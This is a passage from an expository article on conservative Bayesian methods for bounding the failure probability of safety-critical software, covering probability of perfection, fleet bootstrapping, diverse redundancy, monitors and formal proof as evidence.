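The worst prior also depends on the question. In the table of trial values above, the row with the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, 82.8%, has a 70.7% probability of perfection, but other priors give a lower probability of perfection. If faulty systems have a pfd of 1 in 100,000, the same test leaves it at 50.3%. For still smaller pfds it barely moves from 50%, because a test without failures can't rule out faults that it had almost no chance of revealing.

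In the 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues ask about the chance of failure at the next demand. Their expert starts with a different statement, that she is 99% confident the pfd is below 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the chance of failure could be more than 1%, because the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on certain failure, as in the chain-of-confidence formula. A single success rules out certain failure, and the bound soon falls. The table gives the worst case in failures per million demands and shows how it changes if part of her 99% is confidence that the system is perfect.

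| Demands passed | No stated belief in perfection | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,495 | 10,445 | 10,245 | 10,045 |
| 50 | 573 | 521 | 318 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 423 | 189 | 32 |

In the second column, the bound can never fall below 500 per million, the 1 in 2,000 she started with, because the worst prior puts all of the 99% exactly there and successful demands can't move it any lower. Bishop and colleagues think few experts would accept this after a long run without failures. An expert could avoid this by stating her confidence in a second, much smaller pfd, but people are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Stating a belief in perfection is a more natural solution, and even a P of 0.1 takes the bound below 500.

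These results partly support the habit, described earlier, of arguing for a stronger figure than necessary and then treating the weaker one as certain. After 50 successful demands, an expert who was 99% confident in a figure of 1 in 2,000 can safely use 1 in 1,000 in a wider safety case.

Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one measure is not generally conservative for another. The problem appears in their own tables, which give a "conservative" probability of perfection beside each bound on the chance of failure, calculated from the same prior. For a P of 0.9 and 1,000 successful demands, that probability is 93.7%. But the 9% of belief that lies between perfection and 1 in 2,000 could be on pfds so small that the tests can't distinguish them from zero, in which case the probability of perfection rises only to 90.4%.

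Bishop and colleagues say it would be incorrect to use (1 − y)^m as the probability of surviving m demands, where y is the worst-case chance of failure at the next demand. Suppose P is 0.9 and the system has passed 1,000 demands. If the assessor states nothing else, the worst y is about 1 in 25,000, and this formula gives a 67% chance of surviving the next 10,000. The proper worst case is 92.7%. The formula can't give too high an answer, because the average chance of surviving m demands is never lower than the chance at the average pfd. But here its answer is even below P, although a perfect system would survive every demand.

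### Growing the fleet in steps

An airliner's critical software might complete 1,000 test flights before it enters service, while the whole fleet will eventually fly up to a billion. Over a billion flights, the worst case is practically P. Rushby answers that a regulator doesn't have to decide about all of them at once. She needs enough confidence for the few aircraft that will fly in the first few months. If nothing fails, those flights become evidence for the next period and a larger fleet, a process called bootstrapping.

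The following figures are invented. Suppose P is 0.95, each aircraft makes four flights a day, and the software has completed 1,000 test flights.

| Half-year | Aircraft | Flights already completed | Flights planned | Worst-case chance of no critical failure in the half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1,000 | 7,300 | 96.7% |
| Second | 40 | 8,300 | 29,200 | 97.4% |
| Third | 100 | 37,500 | 73,000 | 98.1% |
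| Fourth | 100 | 110,500 | 73,000 | 99.1% |

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier flights went well. Multiplying the four together gives 91.5% for the whole two years, which is lower than the 95% that P alone guarantees. The product is lower because each half-year has a different worst pfd, and no system can have all four.

At each step, the regulator should combine the original P with all the flights so far, rather than use the probability of perfection from the last calculation as a new P. Suppose an assessor starts with a P of 0.5, sees 1,000 successes, and takes the 70.7% from the earlier table as her new P. After another 1,000 successes, she would claim a 91.4% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. The correct worst case, from a P of 0.5 and 2,000 successes, is 89.4%.

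In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues use the method to plan the growth of a fleet, with autonomous vehicles as their main example. They fix the confidence the decision requires and calculate how much further the fleet can operate before confidence drops below that level. They call this the confidence horizon. With a P of about 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, the horizon is five times the operation so far. A pilot fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten.

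A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet grows in proportion to time, and its total operation in proportion to time squared. If the horizon is five times past operation, total operation can grow sixfold, which happens when the total time elapsed has grown by a factor of only √6, or 2.45. After one safe year, the horizon is therefore another 1.45 years, and it lengthens as long as production stays constant. If the company opens a second, identical factory after five years, the horizon drops immediately from 7.2 years to 5.8. Managers can limit such drops by increasing production in stages.

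Rushby considers bootstrapping to be the first scientific explanation of how certification works in commercial aviation. It fits regulators' practice of approving an aircraft after limited test flights and then watching it in service, but that doesn't show that they reason this way or that their unstated P is high enough.

Bootstrapping also doesn't make a faulty system any safer. If the software fails once in 50,000 flights, the first failure will come after 50,000 flights on average, whether the airline takes a month or ten years to fly them. Slow growth does limit the risk that somebody has to approve for each period, and it gives engineers more time to find the fault by other means. Strigini (2023) adds that long safe operation shows that even a system in the "unlucky 10%" can't be very bad. But judged at the start, the guaranteed minimum chance that the fleet will get through its whole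 life without a failure is still only slightly more than P.

The argument no longer holds after a single critical failure, because the probability of perfection drops to zero. The assessor has stated nothing about how bad a faulty system might be, so she must then assume that its pfd could be very high. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this fragility, arguing that when a supposedly fault-free product fails, people normally take it out of service and repair it, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new prior. Otherwise, people show that a design fault did not cause the failure, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable.

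The method also requires future operation to resemble past operation. Safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safety in winter, and a single test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will operate. After each software update, the old evidence may no longer count unless the developers can show that the update didn't make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for something like a self-driving truck in a mine, where the task is limited and engineers avoid changes. They don't expect the conditions to hold for long for self-driving cars on public roads, because developers update the software often. These cars' reliance on machine learning also makes a substantial P hard to believe.

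## How does possible perfection help when one component backs up another?

The worst-case results in the last section require a substantial probability that the whole system is perfect, and few assessors would assign one to a large program. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of code, and according to Littlewood and Rushby nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The hard-wired backup is much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down, so a shutdown fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.

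If the two systems failed independently, their required pfds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would multiply to 1 in 10 million. Confirming that figure by testing the pair would take about 46 million demands, so the assumption of independence needs some other justification, and for two programs the evidence is against independence.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote on the answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked alone from the same specification, each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random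 tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, about 126 inputs would have made two or more of them fail. The actual number was 1,255, and two of those inputs each made eight programs fail.

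Some pairs did much worse than that tenfold excess. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup to version 8.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. The mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

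The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment is a clear counterexample to assuming independence, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how much dependence to expect in her own system.

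Most projects long avoided writing multiple versions of a program because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs cheaply. The lower cost doesn't make the versions more independent, and versions from one model might well contain the same mistakes.

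### Why hard demands defeat both programs

Eckhardt and Lee explained such results in 1985 by supposing that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of the demands on a protection system are hard, such as slow coolant leaks that barely register on the instruments. Two teams each write a program that has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the rest, so each program has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Both fail on 10% × 10% of the hard demands, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands. Multiplying the two pfds would give 1 in a million, a hundred times too low.

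For the general formula, write θ_A for the chance that a program developed as A was would fail on a particular demand, and θ_B likewise. Both vary from one demand to the next, and their averages over all demands are pfd_A and pfd_B. If the teams work separately, their chances of failing on a given demand multiply, so the chance that both fail is the average of θ_A × θ_B:

P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

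The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the covariance is 99 in a million, nearly all of the risk.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams use the same methods. Littlewood and Miller allowed different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), and showed that this diversity makes joint failures less likely. With different methods, the covariance could even be negative, if each team found the other's hard demands easy. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the pair would then be more reliable than independent programs, but describes this as unlikely.

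An assessor who knows both pfds therefore still needs the covariance, and measuring it directly is about as hard as testing the pair. The survey *Modeling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that a second version helps but no agreement about how much.

The problem is easier if one component contains only hardware, because engineers may know how its chance of failure varies between demands. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* uses that knowledge and the software's pfd to derive a useful upper limit on the chance that both components fail together. For example, if the hardware has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing on even the hardest demand, then on average it works on at least 99% of the demands where the software fails.

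### Replacing one pfd with a probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the backup is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. Component A is complex, and the assessor has a pfd for it. Component B, the backup, is simple enough that it may be perfect, and the assessor has a probability of non-perfection (pnp) for it. On any demand, A either fails or works, and B is either perfect or not, which gives four possibilities.

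| | B is perfect | B has a critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A handles the demand** | The system works | The system works |
| **A fails** | B shuts the reactor down | The system may fail |

Only the bottom right-hand cell can contain a system failure. B might still handle the demand there, since its fault may concern some other kind of demand, but Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does. This gives

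P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = pfd_A × pnp_B

The last step also multiplies two probabilities, so it too needs independence, this time between "A fails on this demand" and "B has a fault somewhere". Whether B has a fault was settled when its developers finished it, and the answer is the same for every demand. Learning that B has a fault therefore doesn't change how likely A is to fail on the next demand. If we learned instead that B had *failed on this demand*, A would be more likely to fail too, because B's failure would suggest that the demand is hard.

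In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns. One contains a ball for every possible demand, black if A fails on that demand. The other contains a ball for every program that a comparable team might have written for B, black if that program is imperfect. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't change the chance of drawing one from the other. The paper uses the urns for components that may be nearly perfect, but they work the same way here.

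The proof would not work with just any desirable property of B. Suppose the assessor replaced "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof of correctness". B's proof of correctness might relate to a specification that omits slow leaks. B could then fail on a slow leak, and the bottom left-hand cell of the table would no longer be safe.

For example, if A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B has a pnp of 1 in 100, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing the pair would take about 460,000 demands without a failure, while showing A's pfd would take about 4,600. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from the case for B's perfection. If the assessor knew only that B had a *pfd* of 1 in 100, she could claim a pfd no better than 1 in 1,000 for the pair, because B might fail on every demand that A fails on.

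The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average. If 100 reactors each had a B from a different team and 99 of the Bs were perfect, those 99 reactors would never miss a shutdown. The other reactor might get no help from its B and miss 1 shutdown in 1,000. With a constant pfd of 1 in 100,000, a reactor would have almost a 10% chance of missing a shutdown over 10,000 demands, but here a reactor picked at random has at most a 1% chance of ever missing one.

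### When both numbers are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows pfd_A and pnp_B. In practice she has only beliefs about them, and these may be linked. If A fails in testing, she may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and whether B's developers, who worked from the same requirements, did too. Her probability that the system fails is then the average of pfd_A × pnp_B over the values she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each pair is. This is not generally equal to her average pfd_A multiplied by her average pnp_B.

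Suppose she has a 0.5% doubt that both teams misread the requirements. If they did, A fails on 10% of demands and B is certainly faulty. If they didn't, A has a pfd of 1 in 2,000 and B has a pnp of 1 in 200. Her averages are very close to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the same as before, so multiplying them again gives 1 in 100,000. But the chance that the system fails could be

0.005 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0005

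or about 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the small doubt about the requirements.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for linking the two beliefs is a worry about something common to both components, such as the requirements or a shared sensor. They reject the difficulty of particular demands as a reason, because A fails on hard demands one at a time, while the evidence for B's perfection, such as a machine-checked proof, covers all demands equally. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later allowed another link. Seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is hard, and so lower an assessor's belief that B is perfect. This seems right, since even a careful team is more likely to leave a fault in a program when the problem is harder.

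Littlewood and Rushby put all common doubts into a single probability, C. If a common doubt is justified, they assume the worst: A always fails, B is faulty, and the system fails on every demand. Then

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A is the assessor's average pfd for A, and P_B is the average pnp for B, both assuming there is no common fault. If C is 1 in 100,000 and P_A and P_B have their usual values of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the result is about 1 in 50,000, and half of that risk comes from C.

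They think a C of 1 in 10 million could be plausible for a well-designed pair, but choose the larger value so that it also allows for any remaining link between the beliefs. They took the idea from British assessors, who often refuse to accept any probability of failure below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the evidence.

Even 1 in 100,000 is hard to defend if C is the probability that any common fault exists. The assessor would have to be 99.999% sure that the shared requirements are right, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubted real experts would claim. The figure is easier to defend as the chance that a common fault will defeat the next demand. For example, she might see a 1 in 1,000 chance that both teams misread a requirement that matters on 1 in 100 demands, which gives 1 in 100,000. If such a mistake also makes B useless as a backup for A's other failures, the total is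 about 2.1 in 100,000, almost the same as before.

C also limits the benefit of better components. If A had a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and B a pnp of 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the system's figure would still be about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either claims for much lower probabilities deserve scepticism, or their own method is too crude for such systems because C combines real common faults with what is only a link between beliefs.

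### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) ask the assessor for her beliefs about each component separately. They don't ask her how these beliefs are linked, and instead assume the worst possible link in their calculation.

Suppose she is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 1 in 100. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 1 in 100,000. By the sum of doubts, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 10%. She can therefore be at least 90% confident in the system figure, whether or not her doubts about the two claims are related.

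That result is useful for a safety case whose top claim contains a pfd, but a regulator may want the expected pfd, which also depends on what happens if the claims are wrong. Her confidence is lowest if the two doubts never overlap, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong is then greatest. But the expected pfd is highest if the doubts overlap completely, because her claims don't rule out that, when both are wrong, A always fails and B is certainly faulty. That leaves a 5% chance of certain failure, and an expected pfd of about 1 in 20.

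She can improve on this by saying more. The table applies Littlewood and Povyakalo's formulas to the same two components.

| What the assessor states | Highest expected pfd of the system |
|---|---|
| Only the two claims, each with 95% confidence | 1 in 20 |
| Also that her average for each number is no worse than the claim | 1 in 5,000 |
| The two claims, and certainty that A's pfd is at most 1 in 100 and B's pnp at most 1 in 10 | 1 in 17,000 |
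| Averages of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with standard deviations of the same size | 1 in 25,000 |
| The same averages, and independent beliefs | 1 in 100,000 |

The third row shows another use for a backup claim. She has to be certain of the outer limits, but they can be ten times worse than the main claims and still remove most of the risk.

The formula for the fourth row adds each standard deviation, a measure of how spread out her beliefs are, to the corresponding average and then multiplies the two sums:

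expected pfd ≤ (average pfd_A + its standard deviation) × (average pnp_B + its standard deviation)

Littlewood and Povyakalo had heard assessors say that they multiply deliberately pessimistic figures for the two components, hoping the pessimism will make up for any dependence. The formula shows how much pessimism is enough. In the example of the misread requirements, each standard deviation is about seven times the average, and the formula gives about 1 in 1,600, slightly worse than the true 1 in 2,000. An assessor who doubled both averages to be careful would have reported 1 in 25,000.

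When she can draw complete curves for both beliefs, allowing for a link between them may raise the expected pfd only a little. In one of their examples, the expected pfd is 2.3 in a million if the beliefs are independent, and 3.8 in a million under a closely related formula that allows for any link. But the standard deviations depend heavily on the far ends of the curves, such as the small chance that everyone misread the requirements, and people judge those badly.

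These bounds all rely on Littlewood and Rushby's theorem, so they don't apply if B is too complex to be perfect. For two fallible components, Littlewood and Povyakalo have a separate method that starts from the assessor's probability that the dependence between failures is "not worse than independence". The assessor must justify that probability.

### Monitors and false alarms

Either component can put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down. An aircraft has to keep flying, so B can't switch everything off. Instead, A can do all the work while B monitors for any breach of a safety requirement. If B raises an alarm, the other systems ignore A's output and something else takes over, such as a second computer or the pilots.

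Littlewood and Rushby extend their theorem to this arrangement. An undetected breach can happen only if A breaches a safety requirement and B has a fault that can make it miss a breach, so the rate of undetected breaches is at most A's failure rate multiplied by B's pnp. If A breaches a requirement once in a million hours and B has a pnp of 1 in 1,000, undetected breaches occur at most once in a billion hours on average. Similarly, guidelines for aircraft already suggest that a system needing level A assurance can combine a main component developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

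However, B can also intervene when nothing is wrong, and A can't prevent it. B therefore needs a second pnp, for faults that cause false alarms. Suppose this is also 1 in 1,000, and that a monitor with such a fault raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. On average, there is then one false alarm per million hours. Adding the monitor cuts dangerous failures from one per million hours to one per billion, but adds one false alarm per million hours. This is a large improvement if a false alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, but no improvement if it is as dangerous as the failure the monitor was meant to catch.

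The full formula for risk per hour is

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P_B2)

Here c₁ is the cost of an undetected breach and c₂ is the cost of a false alarm. F_A is A's failure rate, and F_B is the rate of false alarms from a monitor that has a fault that can cause them. P_B1 and P_B2 are B's two probabilities of non-perfection. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of undetected breaches and false alarms caused by anything A and B share, such as a sensor. In the example, M₁ must also be well below one in a billion hours, or the shared parts will account for most of the risk.

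Needless shutdowns matter in a reactor too. A shutdown can be missed only when there is a demand for one, which may come only once a year, but a needless shutdown can happen at any time. Adding B as a backup reduces missed shutdowns but adds B's needless shutdowns to A's.

A monitor that checks A against A's own software requirements would often be useless, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby would instead take the monitored properties directly from the safety case. Developers could then prove a simple monitor correct or generate it automatically from a formal statement of the properties. Such a monitor protects against a mistake in the argument that A has those properties, but not against a hazard missing from the safety case, because it wouldn't check for that hazard.

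The Airbus A340 fuel emergency of 2005 shows how precautions against false alarms can disable a monitor. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one seemed healthier. The selected computer could not send its commands, so fuel stayed in the wrong tanks and two engines stopped. A separate fuel-level monitor could generate a low-fuel warning, but the cockpit warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had better data. The condition made the monitor depend on the same faulty health assessment as the system it was monitoring. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would probably have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

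In 1997, a false alarm from a monitor endangered American Airlines Flight 903. The monitor checked the data on one of the aircraft's electronic networks and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty network. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the alarm reset the network, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

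The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified, so even a pnp of zero would not have helped. Rolling faster than 40 degrees per second is a better sign of a faulty network in some situations than in others, which makes it a matter of reliability rather than perfection. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and that the designers should have considered larger changes, such as extra checks on the data or a fault-tolerant network.

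## What evidence can justify a probability of perfection?

The bounds in the last two sections all start from a probability of perfection, which somebody has to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments for one. The same organisation may have built similar products that turned out to have no faults, or experience may show that its checks catch nearly every fault. They add that neither argument can rest on certainty, because nobody knows whether an old product was free of faults, or how many it had. Assessors can also appeal to formal proof and to the system's own failure-free running, and they can consider civil aviation's long record alongside all of this evidence.

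### The record of earlier products

Suppose a company has built 20 protection systems by the same method and all 20 are perfect. The earlier rule for a company's track record, (n + 1) / (n + 2), starts from a uniform prior and gives the next system a 21/22 chance of being perfect, or about 95%.

Nobody knows that the 20 systems are perfect, though. The company can show only that they have run without failing, and a system with a rare fault could also have done so. The table uses the same prior but varies the chance that an imperfect system would have had no failures in its service so far.

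| Chance that an imperfect system would have run without failing | Probability that the next system is perfect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 52% |

The third row fits systems that have each faced about 1,000 demands and whose faults, if any, give them a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If that pfd is instead 1 in 100,000, the last row applies, and 20 clean records raise the assessor's probability only from 50% to 52%.

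In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues offer what they believe is the first mathematical model of this argument, which companies have long made informally. In their model, a development process has an unknown success rate, the proportion of its products that are perfect. The evidence is that several earlier products each handled the same number of demands without failing. The assessor states one or two beliefs about the success rate, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

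She needs to state more than one belief about the success rate. If she says only that she is 95% sure it is at least 90%, the worst prior puts 95% probability on a rate of exactly 90% and the other 5% on a rate just below it. She can't distinguish those two rates using any record of past products, so she learns nothing from the record.

She does learn something if she adds a second belief, such as being 90% sure that the success rate is at least 99%. The next table gives Zhao and colleagues' results under the simplifying assumption that every imperfect product has the same known pfd. Her doubt that the success rate is at least 90% starts at 5%.

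| Pfd of an imperfect product | Earlier products | Demands on each | Doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Once each product has run long enough to expose its faults, running it longer adds no evidence, but observing more products helps a great deal. If the faults are rare, even 50 products provide little evidence until each has run for a very long time. Even with the best result, 99.95% confidence that at least 90% of such products are perfect, someone could still have a 10% doubt about the next one based on that claim alone.

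Real imperfect products don't all have the same pfd. In the fuller model, the assessor instead states her beliefs about the share of products that have a fault but would still pass the demands. Surprisingly, when she states one belief about that share and one about the success rate, a clean record always *increases* her doubt. In one example, her doubt rises from 5% to 5.7% after ten products without a failure.

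A clean record counts against any process that makes unreliable products. Under the worst prior, the process it counts against least makes slightly fewer than 90% perfect products, and all the rest have faults too rare to show up. So the more clean records an assessor sees, the more she believes the products came from that process, which falls just short of the 90% claimed.

To avoid this, she must again state two beliefs about the success rate. She must also state a maximum for the share of faulty products that pass, and be certain that the true share is no higher. The next table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula, with her doubt again starting at 5%.

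| Ceiling on the share of products that are faulty but pass | Doubt after 10 products | Doubt after 50 products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 6% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 9.99% | 5.2% | 5.6% |

Zhao and colleagues imagine a regulator and a plant operator negotiating over such numbers. When the two nearly agree about the ceiling, they end up with doubts of 0.12% and 0.05%. If the regulator will accept no ceiling below 9.8%, the regulator's doubt instead rises from 10% before the evidence to 11% after it. The ceiling is a judgement about how common nearly perfect products are, and a clean record provides almost no evidence about that. Zhao and colleagues concede that an expert would find the ceiling hard to judge.

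The old products must also be a fair sample of whatever the new one belongs to. That is believable for a line of products from one team that kept its tools, methods, budgets and deadlines much the same. A wider group, such as everything developed to a particular standard, supplies more products, but some producers will be better than others, some failure reports less trustworthy, and the products that come to the assessor's attention may not be typical. Few companies have built 50 similar safety systems. (If the products have faced different numbers of demands, the model uses the smallest number, so it can pay to leave out a product with little service.)

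One component installed at many plants can stand in for many products, since each plant has its own mix of demands. This could supply a large sample for a claim about the component's lifetime at the next plant. It doesn't work for the backup in a pair of components, because it would give the chance that the backup is perfect at a randomly chosen plant, while the formula for the pair needs that chance at the plant where the main component's pfd applies.

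### Counting the faults that remain

An assessor can also estimate how many faults the developers introduced and what fraction the checks removed. Suppose she expects 2 faults and the checks remove 99% of them, leaving 0.02 faults on average. If the original number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, and the checks catch or miss each fault independently, the chance that none remains is e^(−0.02), or about 98%.

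The 98% figure doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption. However the faults are distributed, the chance that at least one remains can't be greater than the average number remaining, so an average of 0.02 guarantees at least a 98% chance that none remain. It is harder to know that the average is 0.02. The estimate of 2 faults must come from comparable work, the 99% must hold for every kind of fault the program may contain, and the repairs must not introduce new faults.

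For example, suppose 1.8 of the 2 expected faults are coding mistakes and 0.2 are misunderstandings of the requirements, and the checks remove 99.9% of the coding mistakes but only half of the misunderstandings. The expected number of remaining faults is then about 0.1, nearly all of them misunderstandings, and the chance of having none is 90%. Doubt about the 99% also lowers the chance of having no faults. If there is a 10% chance that the checks catch only half of all faults, the 98% falls to 92%.

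In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, Bloomfield and Guerra tried fault counting on two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. They treated each review or test as a barrier that stops some proportion of each kind of fault. To estimate that proportion, they divided the number of faults found at the barrier by the number found there or later. The result is an upper limit, because the total leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

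| Barrier | Upper limit in the first project | Published figures from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code reviews | 29–32% | 40–90% |
| Tests | 37–48% | 60–90% |
| Static analysis | 60–77% | 76–86% |

If the barriers miss faults independently, 8% of faults would get past them at the best of these project figures. To catch 99% of faults overall, the customer's final review would have to catch almost 90% of those that remained. The upper limit for that review was 91%, based on very little data.

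The model predicted reasonably well. Fitted to the first project, it gave a middle estimate of about 4 faults remaining in the second, with a 50% chance that the number lay between 2 and 7. Five appeared in the field. Bloomfield and Guerra doubted the second project's records, and one success proves little, but fault counting is clearly better than guessing.

Still, if the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 4, the chance of a fault-free program is under 2%. A claim of perfection needs an estimate that is accurate to within hundredths of a fault, and such an estimate is very hard to check against experience. A company that correctly predicted 0.02 faults per system would have to build 50 systems before it could expect to find one fault.

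Bloomfield and Guerra found that when reviews get worse, the total number of faults detected hardly changes but the number that reach the customer changes a lot, so a normal-looking fault log offers little reassurance. They also worried that the products might contain many hidden faults that almost never cause failures, as one large operating system had. They thought this unlikely for the company's small products, which had been in service for a long time. A novel problem or a project under stress may also produce more faults and worse reviews at the same time. They expected requirements faults to dominate, because the barriers against them were ten times less effective than the barriers against design and coding faults.

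### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input, so it is the most natural evidence for a claim of perfection. To derive a probability of perfection from a proof, an assessor would need to know how often proved software has later turned out to be faulty. There is no large collection of such cases, but researchers have tested several proved systems intensively.

The best known is CompCert, a compiler for C. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and most of CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs, ran the programs through several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced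 wrong code without warning.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs, however, were in parts that its proof did not cover. Some were in an early, unverified stage of the compiler. Others came from the formal description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The tests found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, although the other compilers had many bugs in that part. After the developers made repairs, testing for about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

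Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs were meant to show were correct. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools.

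Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) later looked for such gaps in CompCert itself, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They identified places where a mistake could still lead to wrong code, including the formal models of the source and target languages and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

These studies make it much easier to believe that a proved component behaves as proved, but they don't give a pnp for a system that contains one. Testers found faults in all four systems when the code and hardware needed to run them are included, so an assessor who set a pnp of 1 in 100 because "the software has been proved" would be ignoring the only direct evidence there is. That evidence comes from large or experimental software, and the developers of a simple backup system for a reactor could reasonably hope to do better. They would have to show that somebody had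 checked the specification, the unverified code and the hardware assumptions about as thoroughly as the proof checked the rest.

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe formal verification as especially promising support for perfection. They had no way to include it in their calculation, but they suggest that an assessor could use it informally when choosing a prior.

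### The system's own failure-free running

That calculation concerns a system that has already run for some time without failing. The assessor states P, her prior probability of perfection, and x, her probability that the pfd is worse than some value y. The remaining 1 − P − x is her probability that the system has a fault but that its pfd is no worse than y. The worst prior puts this remainder so close to zero that no test could tell it from perfection, and it puts x exactly at y. After n demands without a failure,

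probability of perfection = P / [1 − x + x × (1 − y)^n]

As n grows, the last term vanishes and the result approaches P / (1 − x), which it can never exceed. If P is 0.5 and she gives a 5% chance to a pfd worse than 1 in 1,000, her probability of perfection rises to 51.6% after 1,000 demands and 52.6% after 10,000, where it stays however many more demands follow. Failure-free operation can rule out the 5%, but not the other 45%, which is her probability that the system is imperfect with a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000.

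The result changes if she can say more about small pfds. The table uses a P of 0.9 and the same pfd of 1 in 1,000.

| What the assessor assumes about small pfds | After 1,000 demands | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Her beliefs about a faulty system follow a smooth curve with one peak | 95.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| A faulty system can't have a pfd below 1 in 1,000 | 96.1% | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |

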